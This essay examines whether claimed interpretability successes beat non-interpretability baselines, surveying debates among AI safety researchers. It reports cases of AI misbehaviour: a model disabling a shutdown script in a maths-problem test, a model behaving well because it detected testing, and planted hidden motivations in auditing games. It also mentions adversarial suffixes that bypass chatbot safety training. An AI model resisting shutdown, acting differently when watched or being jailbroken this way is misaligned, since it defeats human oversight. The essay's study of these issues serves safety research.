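# Did the finding need interpretability? Choosing the baseline against which to judge a claimed success

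## What it means for a finding to need interpretability

Neural networks get their abilities from training, not from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the network uses to turn each input into intermediate numbers, called activations, and then into an output. Interpretability is the study of how this internal computation produces a model's behaviour. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computation into parts that a person can follow. Some researchers also claim practical successes, in which they looked inside a model, found a flaw and fixed it. Critics question whether a team without the internal tools would have done just as well. The dispute sharpened in 2023, when critics asked for head-to-head comparisons.

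A case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how hard that is to answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Researchers studied this with a second model trained to describe activations in words. In one transcript a user wrote in English about sitting up at three in the morning drinking vodka, and the descriptions mentioned Russian several words before "vodka" appeared. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that in five transcripts with five different languages, signs of the language showed up in the activations long before the model wrote a word of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the researchers suspected the training data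 contained foreign-language prompts translated into English, with the answers mistakenly left in the original language, and later found data of exactly that kind.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, carefully says that its interpretability tool "helped" researchers discover the training data that led a model to answer an English question in Russian. Nobody tested whether a team without the tool would have found the data too. Anyone reading the outputs could see the flaw, and one of the supporting checks, in which the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" and still got Russian, used only a prompt and its output. A simple program that flags English prompts with foreign answers would probably have found the bad training pairs, along with many legitimate translation exercises. But someone would have had to think of writing that program, and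 the activation readings gave the researchers a reason to look.

### True, useful, needed

A success story like this one usually makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the finding is true, meaning that the model did fix on the user's supposed native language and that the malformed data caused it. The second is that the finding is useful, because someone can now repair the data. The third is that the finding needed internal analysis. The matching data support the first claim, and retraining without those data would test it harder, but neither is much evidence for or against the third.

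In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, discusses two problems with interpretability insights. The first is that an insight may be illusory. His example is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that mattered to a network's classification, such as a bird's eye and beak. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to an untrained network with random weights and got pictures that looked just as convincing, which suggests that the maps did little more than trace edges. The second problem is that an insight may be true but unimportant. Marks imagines someone noticing that GPT-2, an early language model, represents the phrase "tough luck" with a vector that is too long by one part in a hundred thousand, a fact nobody could use.

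In one case from Marks's own work, the third claim failed while the other two held. The task was to classify professional biographies as those of professors or nurses, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. An ordinary classifier trained on such data learns to detect gender. Marks and his colleagues built a method called SHIFT, which finds the internal units that seem related to gender and switches them off while the classifier trains. They compared it with the one rival they thought could work under the rules of the task. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training as usual does about as well. This doesn't change how closely the units are related to gender or how useful the classifier is, but it shows that building the classifier for this task didn't require looking inside the model.

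Marks argues that beating the best available alternative is evidence that an insight is real and significant, because an illusory one should fail when someone tries to use it. That seems right, but not beating the alternative doesn't show that an insight is illusory. A method that only matches word deletion may still rest on a correct account of the network.

### Four senses of "needed"

Even the third claim is ambiguous. Someone who says that a finding needed interpretability may mean any of the following:

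1. No method that leaves the internals alone could have found it, at any price.
2. No such method would have found it for what the investigation cost.
3. The tool raised the chance of finding it.
4. Nobody would have found it soon by some other route.

The first implies the second, and the second implies the third, so long as the tool works at all. Neither implication holds in reverse. The fourth is a claim about the world, not about one team's methods. A fault that one team could have traced this month only by looking inside the model may turn up next month in a user's complaint, or another laboratory may find it with its own internal tools.

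The language-switching case did not need interpretability in the first sense, since the flaw was visible in the outputs and its cause was in a dataset. There is no evidence either way on the second sense. Filtering the data takes little work once someone has thought of it, whereas training the describing tool requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. The third sense is plausible but unmeasured. The case for the fourth looks weak, because people notice when a chatbot answers in the wrong language.

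Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and asked auditors to identify it. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the describing tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. So the tool passes in the third sense and comes close in the second, at least against the methods tested. It does not pass in the first, because some purely behavioural techniques also do well at this game, as Marks, who worked on the original version, acknowledges. The fourth sense doesn't apply, because the people who planted the motivation already knew the answer.

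### Measuring the difference

The third sense is the easiest to measure. Let S be the share of investigations that succeed within a fixed budget of time, money or queries. The uplift of a tool is then

U = S(baseline + tool) − S(baseline)

with the same budget on both sides. The baseline is whatever the investigator could already do. One success story supplies a single observation of the first term and none of the second, so U has to come from many investigations, some with the tool and some without.

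Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team examines 100 models, each with one planted flaw, and normally has ten hours for each.

| Comparison | S(baseline) | S(baseline + tool) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled questioning, ten hours on both sides | 45% | 50% | +5 points |
| One stock question per model, ten hours on both sides | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| Skilled questioning, five hours without the tool and ten with it | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
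| Skilled questioning, with a tool that eats up time and yields little | 45% | 40% | −5 points |

The 35-point gain in the second row is misleading, because the team would have reached the same 45% by asking better questions. For an investigator who already asks them, the tool adds 5 points. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted decision rules, uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting a white-box tool (one that uses weights, activations or gradients) with information that questioning the model would also have produced. It proposes comparing the tool with a black-box baseline, which is restricted to the model's inputs and outputs and has the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When the models in the benchmark explained themselves truthfully, prompting matched or beat every white-box method.

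The 20-point difference in the third row is not uplift, because the budgets differ and 15 of the points come from the extra five hours. One way to keep budgets comparable is to count tool use against them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent loses two of its turns each time it requests an interpretability tool's output.

Negative uplift, as in the last row, does happen. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an agent 12 auditing tools on top of its default abilities, and on one group of models, 9 of them left it scoring lower than the same agent without them. Not all 12 were white-box tools, so adding tools of either kind can lower performance.

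Even at equal budgets, U depends on what the rules allow the baseline to do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to read a transcript of a model's behaviour and predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Letting the agent consult one of three tools that read activations, up to five times per question, gave no uplift for any of the tools. The baseline agent saw only the transcript. As the paper points out, anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. A baseline allowed to do that would have known the answer, so no tool could have improved on it.

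### The tools, their rivals and a disputed boundary

Several other internal tools recur in this dispute. Feature visualisation searches for the input, usually an image, that most strongly excites a chosen part of a network. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to read off one property, such as whether the model represents a conversation as a test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, and researchers hope each feature has a readable meaning. In the vodka transcript, a feature associated with Russia and Moscow began to fire on the word "next", well before the drink was mentioned. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change what the model does.

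The alternatives to interpretability are more familiar. Prompting means instructing or questioning the model differently, or showing it a few examples. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Dataset search means looking in the training data for the cause of a behaviour. Investigators can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

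Reading a model's written reasoning is sometimes enough to explain its behaviour without interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when told that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. How well reading the reasoning works depends on how much it reveals. In *How to train your model organism*, the more often a model's reasoning openly used its planted bias, the more often black-box audits succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79.

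Not all white-box methods count as interpretability. Fine-tuning uses gradients and alters the weights, yet everyone counts it as a rival to interpretability. People disagree about probes and steering. Marks reserves the word interpretability for techniques that rely on a human understanding of the model's internal computation. His definition excludes a probe used only as a classifier, because the probe works without anyone understanding that computation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has published a lay guide to the field, however, puts linear probes first on its list of techniques and calls them a workhorse of mechanistic interpretability.

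Whether work is labelled interpretability affects who gets the credit, as the leading example from Google DeepMind's team shows, although the team considers the label unimportant. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that detection, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The DeepMind team describes this as a project best done by mechanistic interpretability researchers, "despite not being mech interp". It also lists steering and probing, alongside prompting, among the simple methods to try first.

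The choice of definition can reverse the verdict on a single experiment. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used activations to monitor how AI agents decide to call external software. Probes on the raw activations outperformed probes on SAE features on every predictive measure reported, for both models compared. Under Marks's definition, a baseline beat an interpretability method, but under the broader usage both methods are interpretability, so the working monitor counts as a success for the field. The paper keeps the SAE version anyway because a person can inspect its features when something goes wrong. U does not include this benefit if S measures only accuracy.

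## The critics' case for head-to-head comparison

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, thought that engineers didn't need to settle what counts as interpretability. In early 2023 he published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts about the gap between the large amount of interpretability research and its few engineering applications. He had once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool (any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system), but he lost interest in defining the term. Casper argued that, to an engineer, learning that a model gets 85% of its cases right is the same kind of insight as learning that its dataset has a certain bias or that a circuit (a group of connected units inside the network) does a certain job. In his view, the value of each insight depends on what it helps someone do.

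### One curve for every method

Casper explained the idea with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 a Google image app labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, analyses the model at length. She finds neurons and weights that seem to detect human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five types of evidence for her account. Another researcher edits the model as her account suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people are in it. He suggests retraining the model on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem.

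Casper argues that we should judge different techniques by the same standard. Alice's paper would do well against other interpretability papers, but someone who wants a working classifier should compare it with Bob's suggestion.

The parable can't show how often Alice would lose to Bob, because Casper made up the outcome. Bob also needs to see the training data and have someone retrain the model, which most outside auditors can't do. Google's actual fix was cruder than Alice's or Bob's. As late as 2018, Google was still blocking the label "gorilla" in its app, which took no insight into the network or the data. That fix is as good as Bob's only if the app doesn't need to recognise gorillas.

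Casper wanted tools to be competitive with other methods, not just to work. One of his examples came from a well-known 2017 article on feature visualisation, in which Chris Olah and colleagues described a single neuron as responding to cats, foxes and cars. They checked this reading against real images that strongly excited the same neuron. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the real images. When Borowski and colleagues (2020) had people predict how neurons would respond, real images helped them more than visualisations did.

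A reader objected that visualisations can reveal which aspect of a picture a neuron responds to when the real images leave several possibilities open. Casper accepted that the two might work well together, but he still wanted to see that tested on a task. His concession shows that "competitive" can mean either that a tool beats its rival when each is used alone, or that using both works better than using the rival alone. A visualisation that is less useful than real images on its own may still help someone who already has the images.

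Casper thought that most interpretability papers relied on intuition or on weak, improvised checks. He wanted evaluation on tasks an engineer would care about, and named three tests:

- Use the tool to make novel predictions about how the model will handle interesting inputs.
- Use it to control what the model does, by guiding edits to the model.
- Replace a system that performs a nontrivial task with a simpler, reverse-engineered one.

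In the parable, Alice's account fails the test of control. Replacement is the most demanding of the three tests, because an explanation that can run in place of the network can't leave out anything important. Casper set a small version of this test as a public challenge to recover the program that had labelled a network's training data, once for a small image classifier and once for a one-layer transformer. He admitted this was still a toy problem.

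Passing one of these tests shows that a tool is useful, but doesn't by itself show that anyone needed it. Ordinary testing also predicts how a model will handle new inputs, and fine-tuning also controls what it does. A programmer might even write a simple program to replace the network without ever looking at it. To find out whether the tool was needed, researchers have to give these other methods the same test. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper discussed a benchmark he had helped build for comparing how well tools find planted "trojans", hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

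He also gave readers a way to check their own enthusiasm. He listed useful things that researchers had already done without mechanistic interpretability, and asked how shocked and impressed readers would be to hear tomorrow that someone had done them by studying circuits. Anyone who would be much more impressed by the same results when they came from studying circuits is holding interpretability to a lower standard. There can be a decent reason for this, because a success from studying circuits is also evidence that the analysis was right and might work elsewhere. But that evidence bears on the method's future value and doesn't make the result itself more useful to an engineer.

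Casper objected to exploratory work taking up most of the field's effort, though he did not want it to stop. He also objected to cherry-picked examples and toy tasks. He argued that if a person can easily guess how a network solves a problem, the problem probably didn't need deep learning. Success on such tasks is weak evidence about the systems people worry about.

### Explaining what others have already found

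Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, made a broader attack in August 2023, after rereading Casper's posts. He went through nearly every way interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk. He thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

Part of his argument is that interpretability mostly explains phenomena after someone has found them by other means, and he asked readers for counterexamples. One of his cases was grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new ones right. Researchers observed this before they studied the network's internals. Another was induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. He said that measurements of the model's behaviour had revealed the jump in ability, and the internal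 work showed what coincided with it. He also doubted that interpretability helps anticipate what future systems can do. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell words, but two months later its rival Imagen could, and nobody had used interpretability to predict that.

If Segerie is right about the timing, interpretability wasn't needed to detect these things. It may still have been needed to diagnose them, and the activation readings did help with diagnosis in the language-switching case.

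Segerie also looked at what companies used. The content filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion computed an embedding of each image (a vector that represents it) and blocked the image if the vector was too similar to those of certain taboo concepts. He took this crude filter as a sign that interpretability had nothing more convenient to offer. It is an awkward example under the broad usage that counts probes as interpretability, because the filter reads a network's internal representation. It fits his case better under Marks's definition, because nobody had to understand how the network computes the vector.

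Segerie also applied Casper's question about being impressed to a recent result. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training, without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie thought people in AI safety would have been extremely excited if interpretability researchers had found the same attacks by studying those internals.

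His best-known claim about deception is a forecast. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT-style model, the company was unlikely to have used only interpretability and far more likely to have used regular prompting. More than a year later, he judged the forecast's general direction to be right. The early audits of deceptive abilities he listed were a survey of examples, a demonstration by Apollo Research that used only prompts, and behavioural studies by Anthropic.

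That is a fair record of where early discoveries came from, though Segerie was judging his own forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether interpretability was needed, because far more people prompt models than study their activations, and prompting will naturally find the kind of deception that shows up in answers to prompts. The word "only" also makes the forecast easy to satisfy. The misaligned behaviour that Anthropic uncovered by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with Segerie's wording, since the researchers also used prompts, but it hardly supports the view behind the forecast.

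Segerie's preferred alternative to interpretability was reading what models write. He thought there was about a 60% chance that the first dangerous systems would have to do much of their planning in readable English, while the researcher who had proposed the idea put the chance at 20%. If the systems did plan this way, people could monitor the text instead of the activations.

### Subsidise first, compare in the end

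The most careful argument for comparison came that December, from people who had done interpretability research. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a written dialogue between four people. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, took the sceptical side. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mostly defended the field, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated.

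Greenblatt said Segerie's post had dissuaded him from writing a similar one. But he thought Segerie had overgeneralised from doubts about mechanistic interpretability to doubts about less ambitious uses of a model's internals, and had underplayed the case for putting some resources into speculative bets. Greenblatt wanted projects that used mechanistic interpretability for something useful and compared the result with other methods. He was happy to have "industrial policy", meaning subsidising the work even while it isn't competitive, "but we do actually care about the final comparison". He would be sad if researchers didn't seriously ask whether they could have learned the same facts by just playing with the model, or from simple probing experiments.

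Shlegeris wanted a research approach to show increasing usefulness on some task or to have a clear argument that it will be useful eventually. Nanda basically agreed that the field was not yet useful for anything outside itself, but he hesitated over Greenblatt's phrase "very far from being useful".

Habryka said it would be informative if the neurons associated with murder and deception all fired when someone asked a model an innocuous question, even if the model's written reasoning showed nothing wrong. Shlegeris replied that simpler approaches, such as asking the model questions, were reasonably likely to find the same evidence with less work. Greenblatt would train a probe for murder and deception and see when it fired, since finding individual neurons or features didn't clearly add anything. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, though he would trust an SAE feature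 somewhat more if he could find one.

In the comments below the dialogue, Samuel Marks described a case in which a probe might not be enough. Suppose a model represents both "this is true" and "humans believe this", and the two coincide in every labelled example anyone can produce. A probe trained on those labels might learn either one. Someone with even a rough understanding of the internals might notice that one of the features depends on social reasoning, and discard it. Greenblatt asked where the extra information would come from. If people choose a feature only because it performs well on the labels, they learn nothing that a probe couldn't. Looking at what the feature connects to might add something, but one could examine a probe's connections too. Marks said he would find it very exciting if that worked. Deleting the gendered words from the professor and nurse biographies worked because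 a person could see from the text what was misleading the classifier. It is much harder to say which words to delete to separate truth from human belief.

The sceptics also compared explanations with weaker models. To measure how much of a language model an explanation accounts for, researchers can run the explanation in place of the thing it explains and see how much worse the predictions get. With L for the prediction error, or loss,

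share explained = (L_crude − L_explanation) / (L_crude − L_model)

where L_crude is the loss of some very simple predictor, such as one that knows only how common each word is. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, which he said he should double-check, an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98% on this scale would predict no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90% might therefore describe only abilities that weaker models also have, and miss whatever makes the stronger one dangerous. The best example Nanda could offer was a single attention head (one small component) in GPT-2 Small. His students could account for 77% of its effect, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

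Nanda called the argument compelling, but doubted that anyone needed to explain 99% of a model. He thought that much of the difference between GPT-4 and its predecessor probably lies in a few crucial places where the newer model gets something right that the older one gets wrong. Shlegeris suggested testing this by choosing a task at which a large model is vastly better than a small one, working out an explanation from the large model, and seeing whether adding it to the small model closes 80% of the gap. He expected the attempt to fail, but thought it worth making because so much of Nanda's case depended on the answer.

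### From "not competitive yet" to "unnecessary"

Casper and Greenblatt ask researchers to run the comparison, which interpretability might win. They don't claim that nobody needs to look inside models. Segerie makes a stronger claim, but hedges it with "probably". Even if no interpretability tool is competitive yet, concluding that internal analysis is unnecessary requires several more premises.

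One assumption behind the critics' case is that someone has run the head-to-head comparisons. In 2023 few people had, and the lack of good evaluation was among Casper's main complaints. If nobody has compared a tool with its rival, the absence of a demonstrated advantage doesn't show that the tool is worse.

The contests also have to resemble the problems that matter. Dataset search may be the best way to repair a biased classifier but of little use against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Shlegeris pointed out that a fair trial of the second kind is hard to arrange. If the people who build a deliberately deceptive model work under restrictions, such as using only ordinary training examples, interpretability tools may catch it more easily than they would catch a real one. If the builders have no restrictions, they can optimise against the tools and may defeat ones that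 would have caught a real case.

The critics' argument also assumes that the ranking of methods will last, whereas Greenblatt's subsidy only makes sense if a tool that loses today might win later. The simple method must also remain available, which for Bob requires access to the data and the means to retrain, and for Segerie requires models whose written reasoning reflects what they are doing. Finally, the argument treats the methods as substitutes, but a tool that loses every head-to-head comparison might still raise the success rate if an investigator can use both.

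The least secure of these premises is that the ranking will last, because even Greenblatt allowed that the tools might slowly become useful.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about efficiency. Neither Casper nor Segerie claims that methods that don't examine a model's internals could find everything given unlimited resources, and Casper says that Alice's work might lead to useful insights later. The field's poor record makes it more likely that any particular success would have happened without interpretability tools, but it doesn't prove that it would have.

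### What the critics revised

Segerie later reviewed his post claim by claim and gave each a rough confidence level. He was now unsure of the central claim, rating it 30–70%. He still thought it was basically right, and could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat the classical ones at a practical goal outside toy settings. But he was no longer confident that this would stay true.

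He gave more ground on what interpretability might achieve. SAEs had worked much better than he had expected, given that friends of his had tried the idea earlier without success. He said he had been overconfident in dismissing control through a model's activations as just another form of prompt engineering or fine-tuning, and too dismissive of the value of understanding for its own sake. He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for deception, and proposed saying instead that auditing for it without interpretability was currently much simpler. He hardly changed his view on whether interpretability tools had already outperformed rival methods.

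The most serious challenge to his original argument came from chess. In 2023 he had written that people couldn't learn new strategies by looking inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because researchers had only searched it for concepts that an existing chess engine already used. Schut and colleagues (2023) then extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's internals and helped skilled players learn them. Casper described this as possibly the most impressive interpretability research to date, and as something useful that may have been hard to achieve in another way. Segerie called it very cool, but likened it to a detailed study of behaviour guided by some analysis of the internals. He expected future general-purpose systems to teach people such concepts directly. Even if they do, that doesn't show that people could have learned these concepts another way when Schut and colleagues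 did the work.

Casper made his standard more explicit in a later post, which ranked interpretability research on a scale. The fourth level, "useful engineering", requires a convincing demonstration that interpretability does a task better than other machine-learning techniques. He thought at least one piece of work had reached the low end of that level. The fifth level also requires that the tool help safety more than it helps make AI systems more capable. He thought nothing had reached that level, and that unless something did, the field would have been at best a big waste from the standpoint of safety.

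Nanda, who started on the other side, also changed his view. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Robert Wiblin said Nanda had given up hope that mechanistic interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models and now saw it as one useful tool among many. Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance that it would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

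## The case against judging interpretability by what it beats

Nanda came to see interpretability as one useful tool among many. Other researchers think it is a mistake, or at least premature, to compare it with alternatives on today's tasks. Some of them expect interpretability to do worse for now, but think that is a poor guide to whether the work is worth doing.

### Uses that nobody can name yet

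The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the most general argument in a comment on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He wrote that major discoveries open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Segerie had often written that he didn't see how a technique would help with a problem such as deception. Ngo objected that nobody sees how to do something until someone invents a way to do it.

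Ngo considered interpretability the best hope for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this alone was enough to recommend it. But he didn't think it justified unlimited effort, and based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers, he agreed that people were probably giving the field too much weight.

Segerie replied that the argument proves too much. One could cite Galileo in defence of any research programme with no known use, including those that will lead nowhere. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts encourages his colleagues by listing fields that people once thought irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. His list has the same problem, because every field on it turned out to be useful. To estimate the odds for interpretability,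 one would also have to count the fields that remained obscure.

Someone choosing between programmes therefore needs reasons that apply to one and not to the others. Ngo gave some when another commenter pressed him. The commenter suggested that anyone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning should work directly on theories of it, such as the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how very wide networks learn. In the commenter's view, interpretability could then help by showing where the theories fail. Ngo answered that such theories don't connect what a network learns to the world it learns about, and that earlier learning theory had not helped predict the success of deep networks. He thought interpretability had already found fundamental phenomena, including induction heads.

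This exchange is more useful than the analogy with Galileo because it compares two ways of getting the same thing. Basic science also has baselines. They are other ways to gain understanding, and prompting may not be one of them.

The argument came up again in late 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Asked for his opinion at a workshop, the computer scientist David Bau told the story of Venetian glassmaking and Galileo, which he retells in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected work might produce the most important breakthroughs, but it still wants more researchers to work on problems with measurable results because it expects people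 to do too much of the work they find most appealing. Galileo's example can't settle how much basic research the field needs.

### Tools for building other tools

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Segerie a more specific answer. Speaking for himself, he described his team's interpretability work as mainly a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning things people couldn't previously do with a model. Other safety methods could then use them.

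One of Shah's examples was debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. If a tool could reliably show what topics a model was thinking about, a debater could attack its opponent's private reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah admitted that it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Another example was a tool that finds the consideration a model's decision depends on. Testers could then invent cases in which that consideration changes but the right decision stays the same, and check whether the model still gets it right.

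Comparing an interpretability result with prompting can't measure its value to research that hasn't been done yet. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his group's research as laying a foundation. The group was working on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Much of the later work Olah hoped for depends on untangling these features.

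It is fair to ask such a programme for evidence that people build on its results. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for this evidence in natural language processing. For *From Insights to Actions*, they assembled a citation network of 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people in the field, most of whom did not work on interpretability. They also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on one of the subfield's ten most cited works. Over 33% of those papers proposed new methods, which is evidence against the claim that nobody builds anything on analysis.

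Of the 50 most cited papers from outside the subfield, however, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability or analysis work. Most survey respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without such work, but not impossible. Respondents who worked in the subfield rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, but they also point out that insiders see its average papers, while outsiders may read only the best-known ones.

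The study, however, covers much more than the tools in this dispute, because it includes any research meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. Some of the influential works were datasets used to test models for stereotypes, and such tests need no access to a model's internals. The study also took its measure of heavy influence from a paper database, and we can't tell from a citation whether the later researchers would have had the same idea anyway. One survey respondent complained of being asked whether the work was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time and money.

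A narrower example supports Shah better. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, say that this work recommended no specific action but helped to motivate later methods for editing what a model knows. In 2021 the proposal offered no method to compare with an alternative. The later editing methods can be compared with fine-tuning the model or putting the correct fact in the prompt. Shah's argument is therefore a good reason to delay the comparison, but not to skip it.

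### When the question is about the internals

Some questions seem impossible to answer by studying a model's behaviour. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI gives the example of a scheming model, which behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue some other goal. An honest model and a scheming model may give the same answers on every test. Gao, writing for himself rather than for OpenAI, thinks that understanding the internal computation would make it much easier to tell the two apart.

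He compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can insert commands that print values, learning a little from each run, or use a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Orgad and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for.

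Gao also argues that a field can measure progress without outside contests. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. A well-known 2022 study explained how a small language model chooses between two names when completing a sentence. Its circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out other parts of the network altogether. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

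But an explanation can pass all of these tests and still be unimportant, like Marks's imaginary discovery about the length of GPT-2's vector for "tough luck". Knowing exactly how a small model chooses between two names has little value in itself. Gao argues for such work on the grounds that researchers would learn from an interpretable small model how to make a larger one interpretable. Like Shah's argument, this depends on the promise that later work will build on the result.

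Whether behavioural evidence can help answer a question about a model's internals also depends on why someone asks it. A scientist who wants to know which units carry out a computation has to look inside the model, however much prompting they do. But a company that asks whether its model is scheming usually wants to know what the model will do once deployed. Other evidence counts here too, such as how developers trained the model and how it behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Each of these may be weaker evidence than a reliable reading of the model's goals, but nobody can yet provide such a reading, so it is more useful to compare them with the imperfect interpretability tools that exist.

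One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could fully understand a model. Models absorb more detail about the world than a person could hold, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Less rigorous arguments also have problems, partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers disable one. The commenter still wanted this kind of work to continue because it seemed especially likely to make new things possible and to remain useful for very different future systems.

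Even a claim purely about a model's internals needs a baseline. Orgad and colleagues ask whether the component researchers have singled out explains the behaviour better than the alternatives. A probe may find the same information as a sparse autoencoder with much less compute, or a randomly chosen set of units may do as well as the proposed circuit. These comparisons are still needed even if prompting is ruled out as a baseline.

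### What a score leaves out

Task scores can also change what researchers choose to study. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, distinguishes a scoreboard that rewards learning something real about how a model represents or computes things from one that rewards improving a chosen measure, such as how well a monitor works. The post warns that a field that tries to keep both will end up using only the second. Working with internals takes extra effort that black-box methods don't require. If researchers judge both kinds of method by the same score, the projects that survive will be the ones that raised it, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding.

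The post's main example is the describing tool from the language-switching case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the tool to a given description, and that the tool might describe things the activation doesn't contain. The post concludes that such tools fail on both scoreboards in the long run. That seems too harsh on the practical side, since the tool raised auditors' success rate in Anthropic's hidden-motivation game. But that improvement makes the example a better illustration of the post's main distinction, because people still can't say how the tool arrives at its descriptions.

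*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a related problem with probes that detect deception. Training a probe takes only a few examples, and some probes work surprisingly well beyond those examples. The post argues that a developer who applies a probe without understanding the model has only put off the work of understanding until the probe has to be validated. Even with a good test score, the developer may know little about how well the probe detects a kind of deception that wasn't in the test. Gao similarly criticizes fixes that nobody understands, likening them to switching software settings on and off until a program works again.

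Potts defends analysis more broadly, against sceptics who regard AI as engineering and think that results matter more than anything as vague as understanding. He replies that AI without theories would be like epidemiology without genetics, or structural engineering without models of wind. He also gives examples of interpretability leading to better models, and says there is "very little room" for denying that it helps.

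That claim depends on a generous definition of interpretability. Potts includes loose, improvised analysis of how networks behave, even when it draws on intuition and trial and error. Yet he says he has no success story in safety, and his main example there is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. By his definition, that analysis should count as an interpretability success. If it doesn't, some of the progress he credits to the field elsewhere shouldn't count either.

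His concession still matters because he supports interpretability research. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

Judging research only by whether it feels like understanding is also risky, because people are easily satisfied. When researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to an old microprocessor whose design is fully known, they got plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. Orgad and colleagues argue, as Marks does, that using a finding helps show that it is real. They say interpretability researchers who compare their methods only with one another are "grading on a curve".

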